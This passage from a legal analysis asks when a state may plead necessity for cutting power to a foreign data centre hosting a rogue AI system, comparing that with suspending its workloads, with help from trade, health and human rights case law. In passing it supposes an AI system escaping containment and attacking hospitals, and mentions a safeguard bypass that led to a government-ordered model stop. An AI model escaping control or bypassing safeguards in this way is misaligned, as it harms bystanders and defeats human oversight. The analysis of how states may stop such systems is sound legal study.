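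The Court's 2004 advisory opinion on the wall Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory is much briefer on this point. The Court was not convinced that building the wall "along the route chosen" was the only means of protecting Israel's interests, but it did not name an alternative or explain how it would have tested one. The passage, paragraph 140, appears in the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012), a collection of decisions that apply the articles.

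The reference to the route is still useful because it shows that the Court asked whether Israel needed this wall in this place, rather than a wall in general. By the same approach, A would have to show that it needed to cut off the whole data centre, not just that it needed to do something about the computers in B.

Neither case settles what happens when every effective option breaks the law. Hungary had lawful options, and the Court did not discuss Israel's. If B and the provider both refuse to help, A could easily have no lawful option.

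### The two readings in Enron v. Argentina

An arbitration about a financial crisis contains the most careful discussion of that problem. In the 1990s the American company Enron invested in Argentina's newly privatised energy sector, when Argentine law fixed the peso at one US dollar. As the economy collapsed, Argentina abandoned the fixed rate and converted dollar obligations into pesos under an emergency law of January 2002. *The Enron v. Argentina Annulment Decision* (Wilson, 2012) reports that most foreign investors instantly lost two-thirds of their income. Enron brought a claim under an investment treaty between the United States and Argentina, and Argentina pleaded necessity.

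The tribunal rejected the plea in 2007, reasoning that there are always many ways to address such a crisis. It relied on the economist Sebastián Edwards, who thought Argentina could have devalued the peso and helped people who had borrowed in dollars, without converting dollar contracts. Another economist, Nouriel Roubini, had given conflicting evidence.

In *Decision on the Application for Annulment of the Argentine Republic* (2010), a review committee at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states, annulled the award. It found that the tribunal had applied an economist's opinion in place of the law. The economist, Edwards, could say that other policies existed, but not whether they counted as alternatives under Article 25, and the tribunal had never decided what "only way" meant. In a case against A, an engineer's testimony that someone could have suspended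 the 40 workloads would likewise not settle whether suspension counted as an alternative under Article 25.

The committee described two possible meanings in paragraphs 369 and 370:

- On a literal reading, the plea is available only if there was genuinely no other measure that the state could possibly have adopted. Argentina objected that governments almost always have more than one way to respond to an economic crisis, and the committee agreed that on this reading they could rarely if ever use the plea in one.
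- On a lesser-breach reading, the plea fails only if the state had an alternative that was lawful or that would have been a less grave breach. A state with three effective but unlawful options may use the one that violates international law least.

The committee did not choose between them, since its task was only to review the award. It also left open whether an alternative's chances of success matter and who should judge them.

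### Whether breaches can be ranked

Singh (2010), in *The Enron Annulment Decision’s exposure of Necessity’s Endemic Uncertainty*, finds the lesser-breach reading worrying, although it looks sensible. The reading assumes that lawyers can rank breaches by gravity, but Singh argues that no such hierarchy exists, apart from the special status of peremptory norms. Singh also notes that existing authorities, including *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* and the Commission's commentary, count only lawful alternatives. If unlawful ones counted too, states would lose the plea more often, and its conditions are already very strict.

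The point about authority is strong. The Commission's phrase is "other (otherwise lawful) means", and the words in brackets would be strange if unlawful means also counted. So there is a third reading, the lawful-means reading, which is less strict than the literal one because it ignores unlawful alternatives.

The point about ranking is less convincing, at least for this case. The Commission itself assumes that obligations differ in weight when it describes necessity as a conflict between an essential interest and an obligation "of lesser weight or urgency". A's main options would also breach the same obligation. Breaking into the provider's software to suspend 40 workloads and cutting the power to the building both violate B's sovereignty, and most lawyers could probably say easily which violation is worse.

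The objection is stronger when the options breach different rules. Suppose A could either enter the provider's systems in B or break a trade treaty with C to force the provider to act. There is no accepted way to tell which breach is more serious.

The lesser breach may not be the less harmful measure. Secretly entering a system that also holds B's defence records might be a very serious violation even if no customer lost service, while cutting network connections for an hour might be a milder violation that inconveniences thousands of people. The lesser-breach reading would usually protect bystanders, but it doesn't directly measure the harm to them.

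### Opposite answers to the same crisis

Two other tribunals had already disagreed about Argentina's measures. Both cases involved American investors in the gas sector, the same treaty and essentially the same facts. According to the United Nations collection, the *CMS* tribunal in 2005 quoted the Commission's sentence about costlier and less convenient means, found it persuasive, and concluded that Argentina's measures "were not the only steps available". In 2006 the *LG&E* tribunal found that an economic recovery package was the only means of responding. It accepted that Argentina could have drafted the package in several ways, but thought an across-the-board response, including action on utility tariffs, was necessary.

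Wilson attributes the difference to the *LG&E* tribunal's reluctance to second-guess policy choices that a government had made in an emergency, and considers this deferential approach more sensible than the literal one. ICSID has no appeals procedure and no system of binding precedent, so neither decision overrules the other.

Much also depends on how a tribunal describes the act, because almost any act can be the only way if it is described broadly enough. "An economic recovery package" covers many policies, so few alternatives fall outside it, whereas converting dollar contracts into pesos has several alternatives. A would want to describe its act as "stopping the computers that were attacking us", while B would describe it as "cutting power to a building with 4,000 customers".

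If a tribunal accepted A's description, the words "only way" would not protect the hospital group, because workload suspension and a power cut would both be versions of the same necessary response. The International Court of Justice's remark about the wall's route supports B's narrower description. *LG&E* is weaker authority than it appears, because the tribunal had already excused Argentina under an emergency clause in the treaty and discussed customary necessity only as further support. The tribunal was also judging a national economic programme, which is harder to divide into parts than an operation against 40 identified programs.

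### Suspension, intrusion and the power cut

Suppose that A cuts the data centre's power and pleads necessity. B replies that something else would have stopped the system. Under "only way" alone, the result depends on what that something was:

| Other measure that would have worked | Literal reading | Lawful-means reading | Lesser-breach reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider suspends the 40 workloads at A's request | Plea fails | Plea fails | Plea fails |
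| B orders the provider to suspend them | Plea fails | Plea fails | Plea fails |
| A breaks into the provider's software and suspends them | Plea fails | Plea survives | Plea fails if the intrusion is the lesser breach |
| A destroys the building with a missile | Plea fails | Plea survives | Plea survives |

The first two rows are easy because both routes are lawful. If either would work, A has no excuse on any reading for cutting the power or for breaking in to suspend the workloads. Arimatsu and Schmitt say the same about a host state that is willing and able to stop an attack. A is also free to filter traffic at its own border. If a filter would protect A fully, A cannot plead necessity for anything it does in B, even if the filter is expensive.

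The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports that most of its experts thought a state must accept another state's offer of effective and lawful assistance before it can plead necessity. A minority thought the state need only consider its own capabilities. If C offered to get its company to suspend the workloads, and could do so lawfully, the majority would expect A to accept.

The readings diverge in the third row. Suspension by remote intrusion is itself a breach of B's sovereignty, at least on the strict view that France takes. Under the lesser-breach reading, A must compare the intrusion with the power cut and normally choose the intrusion. Under the lawful-means reading, the intrusion does not count as an alternative because it is a breach, so "only way" would not prevent A from cutting the power.

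The literal reading rules out both the power cut and the break-in, because A could have done either one instead of the other. A state with just one unlawful option could therefore use it, while a state with two could use neither. The last row is stranger still, since the possibility of a missile strike would defeat A's plea for something milder. The *Enron* committee thought a tribunal could adopt the literal reading, but it's hard to see why states would want a rule with these results.

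The authorities best support the lawful-means reading. Under it, A may still have a duty to choose the intrusion, because the Commission adds that the plea does not cover "any conduct going beyond what is strictly necessary for the purpose". If A can stop the system by suspending 40 workloads, cutting off 4,000 customers seems to go well beyond that.

In 1837 British forces entered the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a ship that was supplying rebels in Canada. The Commission regards the incident as really a case of necessity. Britain's envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted that such action must be "strictly confined within the narrowest limits imposed by that necessity".

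Arimatsu and Schmitt state the duty most clearly. They read "only way" as implying that, among measures with roughly equal chances of success, a state may use only the one that least harms other states. They reason that the victims of the response may have had nothing to do with the threat, so allowing more harm than the situation requires would defeat the purpose of the rule.

A could answer that "strictly necessary" limits only how far a state takes its chosen measure, not which measure it chooses. On that reading, A might have to restore the power once the system has stopped, but could still choose to cut it. The reading is possible, but the distinction is weak, because a power cut stops everything else in the building along with the 40 workloads, and from B's side stopping everything else is excessive. Arimatsu and Schmitt are probably right, although no court seems to have applied their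 version of the duty to a choice between two breaches.

A may also lack the skill to carry out the intrusion. If C has it, it is unclear whether C may lawfully help. Arimatsu and Schmitt explain that this depends on whether necessity justifies the act or merely excuses the state in danger. If it justifies the act, C can take part. If it is only an excuse, it covers A alone, and C would arguably be responsible for its own breach. The Commission's commentary does not resolve the issue. Treating necessity as only an excuse could deprive A of the expert help it needs to spare the hospital group.

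### States that contributed to the danger

A state cannot plead necessity if it "has contributed to the situation of necessity". The Commission requires the contribution to be "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the International Court of Justice held that Hungary could not rely on a situation it had helped to bring about "by act or omission".

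The *Enron* committee found the condition that the state must not have contributed to the crisis as unclear as "only way". Read literally, it would defeat the plea whenever the state's conduct had any causal link to the crisis, however small or unforeseeable. The original tribunal seemed to require fault, but it did not say whether the state must have intended the crisis or whether carelessness was enough. It found that Argentina had contributed because the causes were partly domestic. The committee annulled that finding as well, since an economist's view that a government's policies were misguided doesn't show that the government contributed in the legal sense.

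A's contribution would be clearest if its own agency had built the AI system and run it without adequate containment. A could then hardly plead necessity when the system escaped. If a private company in A built it, the company's mistakes are not automatically A's. B would have to point to something A itself did or failed to do, such as ignoring specific warnings from its own regulator.

The case is harder if A had nothing to do with the system but never arranged a way to suspend workloads. It may have no emergency contact at the major cloud providers and no agreement with B on urgent requests. When the attack comes, nobody at the provider can verify A's request in time, and the power cut is the only option left.

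B could argue that A contributed to its own lack of options by failing to prepare. The article refers to a "situation of necessity", which arguably includes the lack of other options as well as the danger, and the Court has said that a state can contribute by omission. There is also a practical reason to accept the argument. "Only way" refers to the options a state has when it acts, so a state that neglects to prepare has fewer of them and can more easily meet the test. The rule on contribution is the only part of Article 25 that could remove that advantage.

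A would answer that it could not have made these arrangements without the agreement of both the provider and B, and that B is just as much to blame if it never set up a channel for such requests. A's failure also did not release the system or cause it to attack anyone.

A probably does not lose the plea merely because it failed to prepare. That failure looks incidental, particularly while few states have such arrangements. The answer could change if A had turned down an emergency channel offered by B or the provider, or had abandoned one that worked, because A's own omission would then directly explain why only the power cut remained. No court appears to have decided a case of this kind.

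### Government positions and the use of force

A few governments have said that necessity applies to cyber operations, and Arimatsu and Schmitt quote statements by three of them from 2019 to 2021. France does not rule out pleading necessity against a cyberattack that falls short of an armed attack but poses a serious and imminent danger to a vital interest. The Netherlands mentions situations in which virtually the entire internet becomes inaccessible or financial markets suffer severe shocks, and counts the electricity grid, water supply and banking among essential interests. Germany says that large-scale functional impairment can be a grave peril even without physical injury. It also says that the threshold of gravity should be lower the more important the interest is to the state's basic functioning.

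These statements would help A show that a system disrupting its banks or emergency services is a grave peril. They are less useful for choosing between suspending workloads and cutting power, because they mainly concern which dangers justify a response. The Dutch examples also set a high standard, and the intrusions by AI agents in 2026 fell far short of it.

It is disputed whether necessity can ever excuse the use of force, and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts were divided. Some held that only self-defence or authorisation by the UN Security Council can make force lawful, and that force by its nature harms an essential interest of the other state. Others would allow it in limited circumstances, because a state might otherwise have no remedy against a serious operation that is not an armed attack and that it cannot attribute to any government. A is in a very similar situation.

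The Commission leans towards the stricter view. It says that Article 25 is not meant to cover conduct that other rules already regulate, and that the rules on force are particularly important here. Belgium invoked necessity for its military intervention in the Congo in 1960, but the Security Council did not discuss the plea as such. Arimatsu and Schmitt note that the ban on pleading necessity for breaches of peremptory norms does not decide the issue, because only aggression, and not every use of force, violates a peremptory norm.

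The dispute gives A another reason to prefer the selective measure, since a deadly power cut is much more likely to count as force. Arimatsu and Schmitt note that a lasting loss of function can be enough, so an operation that permanently disables the provider's servers without physically damaging them might count too. If the stricter view is correct, A could not plead necessity for either operation, even if it had tried everything else.

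## What makes a gentler measure a real alternative

A duty to prefer the gentler measure helps B only if A had a gentler measure to choose. B will say that someone could have suspended the 40 workloads. That counts against a power cut only if suspension would have been less harmful, effective enough, and available when A had to act. The authorities on self-defence and the plea of necessity explain these three conditions only briefly. Trade tribunals, health lawyers and human rights bodies discuss them in much more detail, though for quite different purposes.

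### Less harmful to whom

Each of these fields counts a different kind of harm. Trade lawyers measure how much a state restricts trade. The International Health Regulations, which limit what states may do to travellers and goods during an outbreak, cover both interference with travel and trade and intrusion on individuals. Human rights lawyers look at the harm to the person whose right is at stake. When Arimatsu and Schmitt discuss necessity, they compare measures by the harm to other states. Depending on the approach, the 4,000 customers in B matter because of their lost business, because of their rights, or only as part of the harm to B.

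Even if everyone agrees to count harm to bystanders, they still have to weigh the number of people affected against the severity, duration and reversibility of the harm. A ten-minute outage for 4,000 online shops affects more people than the loss of one hospital's patient records for a day, but most people would consider the hospital's loss worse. An hour-long power cut may also corrupt databases that take a week to repair. No treaty seems to rank these factors. A would probably be safest if it put danger to life first, permanent damage second and the number of people affected third.

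Which measure is gentler depends on the facts. Suppose the AI system is the only tenant of a small building, but its traffic leaves through eight internet addresses that the network operator shares among 900 customers elsewhere in the city, including an ambulance dispatcher. Blocking those addresses would cut off all 900 customers. Cutting the building's power is a broad measure, but it would harm almost nobody. If the same power line also supplied a row of houses, blocking the addresses might be gentler.

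Gruetzemacher's classes, which place network shutdowns below power shutdowns, are therefore a poor guide for single buildings. The harm also depends on how well the bystanders have prepared. Gruetzemacher recommends investing in food supplies, medicine supply chains and spare power capacity so that emergency shutdowns do less damage. But if B makes its hospitals robust enough to survive an outage, B will find it harder to argue that A's power cut was much more harmful than suspension.

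### Effective enough: asbestos and old tyres

The most exact case law on effectiveness comes from the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization, which heard appeals in disputes between members. The GATT, the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a state depart from its rules where this is "necessary" to protect life or health.

In *EC–Asbestos* (2001), Canada challenged a French ban on asbestos, arguing that France could have allowed "controlled use", in which people go on working with asbestos cement under safety rules. France wanted to halt the spread of asbestos-related health risks, and the WTO Appellate Body held that France could not reasonably be expected to adopt a measure that involved "a continuation of the very risk" it wanted to halt. The evidence indicated that even careful controlled use could leave a significant risk of disease, and that its effectiveness was particularly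 doubtful among builders and people doing home repairs, the main users of asbestos cement.

Canada also argued that a state may dismiss an alternative only if it is impossible to carry out. The Appellate Body disagreed and treated difficulty as one of several factors, including how far the alternative serves the state's aim. It added that the more important the aim, the easier it is to accept a measure as necessary. This would help State A if the AI system were disabling its emergency services, but not if the system were sending junk mail.

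*Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* (2007) was about a Brazilian ban on importing retreaded tyres, which are used tyres with a new tread. They wear out sooner than new ones, and piles of waste tyres can catch fire and breed mosquitoes that carry disease. The European Communities challenged the ban. The WTO Appellate Body described the analysis in these steps:

1. A panel weighs the importance of the interest, the measure's contribution to its objective and the amount of trade it restricts.
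2. If the measure looks necessary, the panel compares it with alternatives that restrict trade less "while providing an equivalent contribution to the achievement of the objective".
3. The complaining state has to name those alternatives.
4. The defending state may answer that an alternative would not achieve its chosen level of protection, or is not reasonably available.

In the invented case, B would name workload suspension, and A would have to explain why it was not good enough, but would not have to rule out every conceivable measure in advance. A's burden is probably heavier under Article 25, because the article's negative wording suggests that A must prove its act was the only way.

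Several of the European Communities' proposals failed because Brazil had already adopted them. These included encouraging the retreading of Brazil's own tyres, enforcing a separate ban on imports of used tyres, and collecting waste tyres. The Appellate Body said that substituting one part of the policy for another would weaken the policy "by reducing the synergies between its components". With both import bans in place, for example, retreaded tyres had to come from Brazilian companies, and those companies in principle had to use Brazilian tyres, so fewer Brazilian tyres became waste.

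A state could abuse this reasoning. State A, for example, might put suspension, an address block and a power cut into one emergency plan and then argue that none of them is an alternative to the others. A tribunal should therefore look at what the power cut adds to the other two measures. The block and the suspension complement each other, because the block can stop the system from copying its weights out while engineers search for the workloads. If the engineers then suspend all 40 workloads, the power cut would help only if they had missed one. It may even hinder them, since they cannot examine a machine that has no power.

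B can also combine measures. The panel in the tyres case concluded that the proposed alternatives would not eliminate the risks "either individually or collectively", and the Appellate Body relied on that conclusion when the European Communities complained that nobody had assessed the alternatives together. B could therefore propose suspension, cancelled access keys and an address block as a package, even if none would be enough alone.

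The Appellate Body also considered the alternatives' own risks. Landfills can leak toxic substances, and burning tyres can release toxic fumes, so neither counted as a reasonably available alternative. A could make the same argument about breaking into the provider's control software. A mistake there might stop customers' machines in many buildings, which could be worse than a power cut in one.

### The health and human rights formulas

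Under Article 43 of the International Health Regulations, extra health measures that a state takes on its own initiative may not restrict international traffic or intrude on individuals more than other measures that the state could reasonably take and that "would achieve the appropriate level of health protection". The amendments that took effect in September 2025 did not change this wording. The article does not cover internet traffic, because traffic here means travellers, baggage, cargo and the like, but it is one example of how states have written such a duty.

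It is not obvious who decides what level of protection is "appropriate". Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* (2026), a summary of the Regulations, paraphrases the duty as a comparison with alternatives that would achieve "the same level" of protection. That version is easier to apply, but it changes the meaning. If an alternative must achieve the same level as the disputed measure, the state sets the standard by choosing the measure. The Regulations' actual wording at least allows another state to argue that the level was too high. But it doesn't tie states to the level set by the World Health Organization (WHO), because Article 43 also permits measures that protect health better than WHO's recommendations.

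*The Stellenbosch Consensus on Legal National Responses to Public Health Risks* (Habibi, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed study of the article, and grew out of a conference of 14 international health lawyers. It concludes that the ordinary meaning of the words does not settle how states should compare alternatives, or what an appropriate level of protection is. No court or tribunal had interpreted the article when it was written.

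The strictest test comes from human rights law. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999) explains when a state may restrict freedom of movement under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A restriction must be "the least intrusive instrument amongst those which might achieve the desired result". It must also suit its protective purpose and be proportionate to the interest it protects. A state can therefore choose the gentlest effective restriction and still break the rule.

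The Committee applies these requirements to individual decisions as well as to legislation, and expects officials to give reasons. For example, it says a state could not stop someone from leaving the country merely because that person holds state secrets. By analogy, A would find it hard to justify cutting off a hospital merely because it rents space in the same building as the AI system. The analogy is limited because losing a server is not a restriction on movement. The Committee's general comments are also influential interpretations but not binding.

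The formulas differ more than their similar wording suggests:

| Rule | Harm that counts | How well the gentler measure must work |
|---|---|---|
| GATT Article XX(b), as the WTO Appellate Body applies it | Restriction of trade | "equivalent contribution", at the level of protection the state has chosen |
| International Health Regulations, Article 43 | Restriction of international traffic; intrusion on persons | It "would achieve the appropriate level" |
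| General Comment 27 of the UN Human Rights Committee | Intrusion on freedom of movement | It "might achieve the desired result" |
| Article 25, as Arimatsu and Schmitt read it | Harm to other states | Roughly the same chance of success |

A measure that may well fail could still count as an alternative under the human rights formula, which requires only that it "might" work, but not under the health formula, which requires that it "would".

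### Whether anyone can carry it out

Suspending the workloads is available only if A can reach the provider in time, the provider is willing to act or some government can compel it to, and the engineers can identify the right workloads.

In the tyres case, the WTO Appellate Body repeated its earlier view that an alternative is not reasonably available if it is "merely theoretical in nature", such as a measure that the state is not capable of taking or one that involves "prohibitive costs or substantial technical difficulties". Because a country's own capacity matters, a poor state may be able to reject a measure that a rich one could not. This test is more lenient than the International Law Commission's view that necessity is no excuse if lawful means are merely costlier or less convenient.

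The European Communities objected that the panel had confused high costs with prohibitive ones, but the Appellate Body called that distinction artificial. The cost of recycling mattered because it limited the number of tyres that recycling could dispose of. A could argue similarly that searching the data centre for 40 workloads was so laborious that engineers could have checked only a fraction of the machines before the attack did its damage, but the engineers' fees alone would not be enough.

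A provider may refuse to help because it doubts A's evidence or fears claims from its customers. Suspension remains an option if B can order the provider to act, so A needs to know what powers B has. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping AI systems. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may resume.

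Some existing rules would not help in the invented case. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". That helps whoever operates the system, but not necessarily a cloud provider hosting a copy that nobody operates. Perez proposes an emergency power to order interruption at the infrastructure level, which is closer to what B would need.

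B may be able to use general laws on crime, telecommunications or emergencies, so the survey does not prove that B would be powerless. In June 2026 the US government stopped the use of two Anthropic models through export controls, which Perez notes are not a dedicated system for governing AI. If B has such a general power and would use it, A cannot dismiss suspension just because B has no AI statute.

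Lack of legal authority may also be a smaller problem than lack of technical capacity. Perez analysed 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of them. Where someone could have stopped the system but did not, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms. For agentic systems, which take actions on their own, it was mostly technical capacity. The percentages are rough, because two language models classified the incidents, though under a protocol fixed in advance, and reported incidents may not be typical. Still, they suggest that even if B passed a good law, the provider might have no quick way to comply.

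The June 2026 episode also shows how a selective measure can fail because nobody can identify its targets. As Perez describes it, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from the two models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. Anthropic later trained a classifier, a program that detects and blocks certain requests, to stop the safeguard bypass that had concerned the government. Global access returned on July 1.

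So the gentler measure that eventually worked differed from the one in the order, and it took more than two weeks to put in place. In the invented case, A should consider other gentle options if the provider cannot identify the 40 workloads. Pausing all new accounts, or everything one suspicious customer has rented, might be enough. But if a state's emergency services will fail tonight, a measure that will take two weeks to prepare is not available to it.

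### States that accept no risk

The freedom to choose a level of protection creates a serious problem. Suppose A announces that it will accept no risk that any part of the AI system keeps running. Suspension depends on engineers finding every workload, and they might have missed one, so suspension can't meet A's chosen level, and probably no other gentle measure can either. A could use the same reasoning to cut off a whole region, because a copy might be running in a nearby building.

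The European Communities made a similar complaint in the tyres case. They said the panel had counted a measure as an alternative only if it prevented waste from imported retreaded tyres, which ruled out better ways of managing waste. The WTO Appellate Body disagreed, because Brazil wanted to reduce the risks of accumulated waste tyres "to the maximum extent possible", and preventing waste did this better than disposing of it afterwards. In trade law, a state that sets an ambitious target can therefore exclude many alternatives.

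B's best reply is that a power cut doesn't guarantee zero risk either. Backup generators may keep the machines running, and a copy of the system may already have left. Under the "equivalent contribution" test, suspension has to match what the power cut would actually achieve, not what A hoped it would achieve. A could answer that it is entitled to its desired level of protection and that suspension falls short of it, but that is no reason to prefer the power cut if it falls short too.

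That reply fails if the power cut would be even slightly more reliable. A tribunal would then need to limit the level of protection that A may claim, and it could find a few possible limits in the trade and health rules.

State A must act in good faith. In the asbestos case, the WTO Appellate Body said that a state may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. A could therefore rely on a respected laboratory's view that the engineers would miss some workloads, even if most experts disagreed. But it could not in good faith adopt a zero-risk policy afterwards to defend a power cut it had ordered for other reasons.

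Evidence also matters when a state rejects a gentler measure. France had scientific evidence that controlled use of asbestos would still be dangerous, and all four experts whom the panel consulted agreed that asbestos cement was a health risk. The Appellate Body did not require France to quantify that risk. Article 43 obliges states to base their decisions on scientific principles and the available evidence, or on other available information if the evidence is insufficient. Habibi and colleagues conclude that there must at least be a rational and proportional connection between the evidence and the state's aim. A should therefore be able to explain how a workload could escape the engineers' search in this particular data centre, and a general claim that software is unpredictable would not be enough.

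The last is consistency. The GATT exception does not protect a measure applied in an arbitrarily discriminatory way or as a disguised restriction on trade. Brazil's ban in the tyres case passed the necessity test, but Brazil lost on this point because it exempted imports from its partners in the South American trade bloc Mercosur and its courts had let in large numbers of used tyres. A tribunal could look at how A treats a similar AI system in a data centre at home. If A suspends workloads there and cuts the power only abroad, it does not really have a zero-risk policy.

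A state can be consistent and still treat some dangers more strictly than others. France allowed substitutes for asbestos that might also have been harmful, and the WTO Appellate Body accepted this because the substitutes were less dangerous. Likewise, A could treat a system that attacks hospitals more strictly than one that steals computing time.

Even a sincere, well-supported and consistent zero-risk policy affects only the comparison between A's measure and gentler ones. The measure may still be disproportionate. A plea of necessity under Article 25 also fails if the measure seriously impairs an essential interest of B, however little risk A was willing to accept.

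### Whether the tests carry over to general international law

Trade rules would apply directly to only a small part of this problem. If A has promised other WTO members access to its market for cloud services and then blocks B's providers at its own border, it may need to rely on the exception in the WTO's services agreement, which resembles the one in the GATT. A could also invoke the security exception, which in the GATT version gives a state more discretion because it covers action the state "considers necessary" for its essential security interests. Neither exception would excuse A for violating B's sovereignty by cutting power in B.

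A court judging the power cut would therefore have to borrow the tests. An ICSID tribunal borrowed one in *Continental Casualty v. Argentina* (2008), another American investor's claim about Argentina's financial crisis. The investment treaty allowed measures "necessary" to maintain public order or protect essential security interests. The investor argued that "necessary" meant indispensable, as under Article 25. The tribunal instead used the WTO test, because the clause came from older US commercial treaties whose wording reflected the GATT.

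A measure can be necessary under that test without being indispensable, but it must be closer to indispensable than to merely helpful. The tribunal found that Argentina's measures, which included a bank freeze and the conversion of dollar contracts into pesos, had made at least a material or decisive contribution to dealing with the crisis. It then asked whether Argentina had reasonable alternatives at the time that would have given equivalent relief, and whether different policies earlier would have avoided the situation. Argentina's defence succeeded for most of the measures.

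The inquiry into earlier policies could hurt A's case if A never arranged an emergency contact with the major cloud providers. Article 25 covers such a failure, if at all, through the rule that a state must not have contributed to the situation. Under the approach in *Continental Casualty*, B could argue more simply that preparing in advance was a reasonable alternative.

There is a good case for borrowing from other areas of law. The *Enron* committee left open what counts as an alternative under Article 25, and the WTO Appellate Body has answered many of the same questions. In the asbestos case, it quoted a standard under which a state with no fully lawful option reasonably available must choose the available measure with "the least degree of inconsistency" with the treaty. This is essentially the lesser-breach reading of "only way", and it shows that tribunals can apply that reading, at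 least when the breaches all fall under one treaty. The health and human rights rules also require a comparison with gentler measures, which suggests the idea is not limited to trade.

However, *Continental Casualty* is weak support for changing Article 25. The tribunal said it was not applying the customary rule and, for most of the measures, did not say whether Argentina would have satisfied it. It explained that Article 25 is strict because a state can invoke it against any international obligation. The clause in the investment treaty limited only that treaty's obligations. IISD's *Continental Casualty v. Argentina*, a summary of the award, also presents the WTO standard as a replacement for the one in Article 25, not as an interpretation of it.

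Sloane warns more broadly against treating legal concepts as the same because they share a name. In Sloane's view, necessity works well in trade law because the treaties define it for a clear purpose and effective institutions control its use. The general plea has no comparable institutions. Sloane also worries that a state could get "two bites at the apple", first under a treaty's own necessity clause and then under Article 25. If the general plea became as flexible as trade law, the second attempt would be much easier.

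The most important difference is where the measure takes effect. France and Brazil each chose a level of protection for people in their own territory. Their bans cost foreign exporters sales, but they applied at home. If A cuts power in B, it imposes its own tolerance for risk on B's territory, and B's hospital patients bear the harm. A state is allowed to choose its level of protection because it governs its own territory, and here that reason favours B.

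A court could still borrow the practical parts of the trade cases. It could sensibly ignore purely theoretical alternatives, consider the risks an alternative creates, and expect B to say what A should have done instead, since B knows much more than A about its own emergency powers and the provider. But A's declared level of protection should carry much less weight than it does in trade law, and A should have to show that suspension would have left a danger serious enough to justify cutting off the other 4,000 customers.

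## Whether the gentler measure must be tried first, and when a broad one must end

When A defends a power cut, it will say that suspending the 40 workloads could not have stopped the system in time. B may answer that A skipped a step, and that complaint can mean three different things:

- A had to try the suspension and could cut the power only once it had failed.
- A had to consider the suspension and find, on good grounds, that it would be inadequate.
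- A had to ask B or the provider to act before acting itself.

Writers on self-defence speak of "last resort", which could refer to any of these duties. A could meet one without meeting another. It could ask B for help, be refused, and never consider whether a filter at its own border would be enough. It could also study the suspension carefully and reject it without contacting anybody.

### Whether the gentler measure has to fail first

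Article 41 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council order measures that do not involve armed force. Article 42, in the United Nations' *Chapter VII*, lets it use force if it considers that such measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". The Council therefore doesn't have to try sanctions first if it expects them to be inadequate. *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace*, a United Nations guide to the Council's practice, includes both possibilities in its paraphrase of Article 42.

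The analogy with A is imperfect. Article 42 depends on what the Council "considers", whereas the International Court of Justice held in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* that a state pleading necessity is not the sole judge of whether it meets the conditions. Article 41 also sorts measures by whether they use armed force rather than by how much harm they do. It lists the complete interruption of "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication" among the milder options, so severing all of B's internet links would count as milder than a small military strike.

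The correspondence about the *Caroline*, the ship that British forces destroyed in 1837, supports the same conclusion. *The Diplomatic and Official Papers of Daniel Webster* (1848) include the letter of April 1841 in which Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote that Britain would have to show that a warning to the people on board "was impracticable, or would have been unavailing", and that "it would not have been enough to seize and detain the vessel". He did not require Britain to have tried either measure first.

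Lord Ashburton, Britain's envoy, answered in July 1842 that the expedition had set out to capture the ship, expecting to find it on the British side of the border. It was moored on the American side instead, and the current was too strong for the British to carry it off, so they burned it. Both governments thus accepted that the possibility of seizing the ship mattered. Webster closed the matter that August without agreeing that Britain's facts were sufficient.

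Britain claimed that it bombed the tanker *Torrey Canyon* only after all other means had failed, which would make the case a precedent for trying everything else first, but the parliamentary record is less clear. In the April 10 debate in Hansard (1967), the official record of the British Parliament, Home Secretary Roy Jenkins described three courses of action.

Britain considered two gentler measures before bombing the tanker. Pumping the oil into other ships would have protected the coast best, but Britain rejected this on expert advice. The tanker's own pumps were dead, other pumps would have needed weeks or months of calm weather, and a spark could have caused an explosion. The next best course was to refloat the ship, which a Dutch salvage company tried to do until the hull broke in two on Sunday, March 26, eight days after the grounding. Britain started bombing on the afternoon of Tuesday,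 March 28, when there was no longer any hope of towing the front part away.

Britain may not have thought that the law required it to try even the refloating, which makes the episode weak evidence of customary law. The prime minister, Harold Wilson, told Parliament on April 4 that national and international law had never inhibited the government (Hansard, 1967). Britain also had selfish reasons to wait, since bombing, which Wilson called "a great gamble", might have released up to 90,000 more tons of oil near its own beaches. A has less reason to be patient, because most of the damage from a power cut in B would occur there.

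These sources support a duty to consider the gentler measure, but not a general duty to try it first and see it fail. Considering it properly can sometimes mean trying it. If the provider can pause the workloads within minutes and nobody knows whether that will end the attack, A can hardly call the pause inadequate without letting the provider try. B has a weaker case for a trial if the trial would be slow or could make things worse, as a spark on the tanker's deck might have done.

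### Preparing the broad measure in the meantime

Sir Keith Joseph, for the opposition, accepted in the 1967 debate that it may have been right to try refloating first, but he complained that the government had made no preparations to burn the oil during the first three and a half days, when the weather was calm. Jenkins had said when opening the debate that scientists had been working on the problem almost from the beginning but were not ready for practical experiments until the Easter weekend.

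Joseph's point also applies to A, whoever was right about the tanker. If A prepares the power cut while the provider searches for the workloads, it loses little or no time to the search. If it prepares nothing, it will have to abandon the suspension earlier, and B can say that A created its own shortage of time.

Preparation can also narrow the broad measure. Jenkins said that explosive charges on the tanker's deck would probably have been more precise than bombs, but bad weather ruled them out in the second half of the week. Another member, Reginald Bennett, had asked why nobody placed them earlier. Wilson answered that the ship was "a floating bomb", though Joseph pointed out that the crew and the salvage team had been on board at the time. In the invented case, A might ask the data centre's operator on the first day how to isolate a single hall. The other halls could then stay on if the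 suspension failed.

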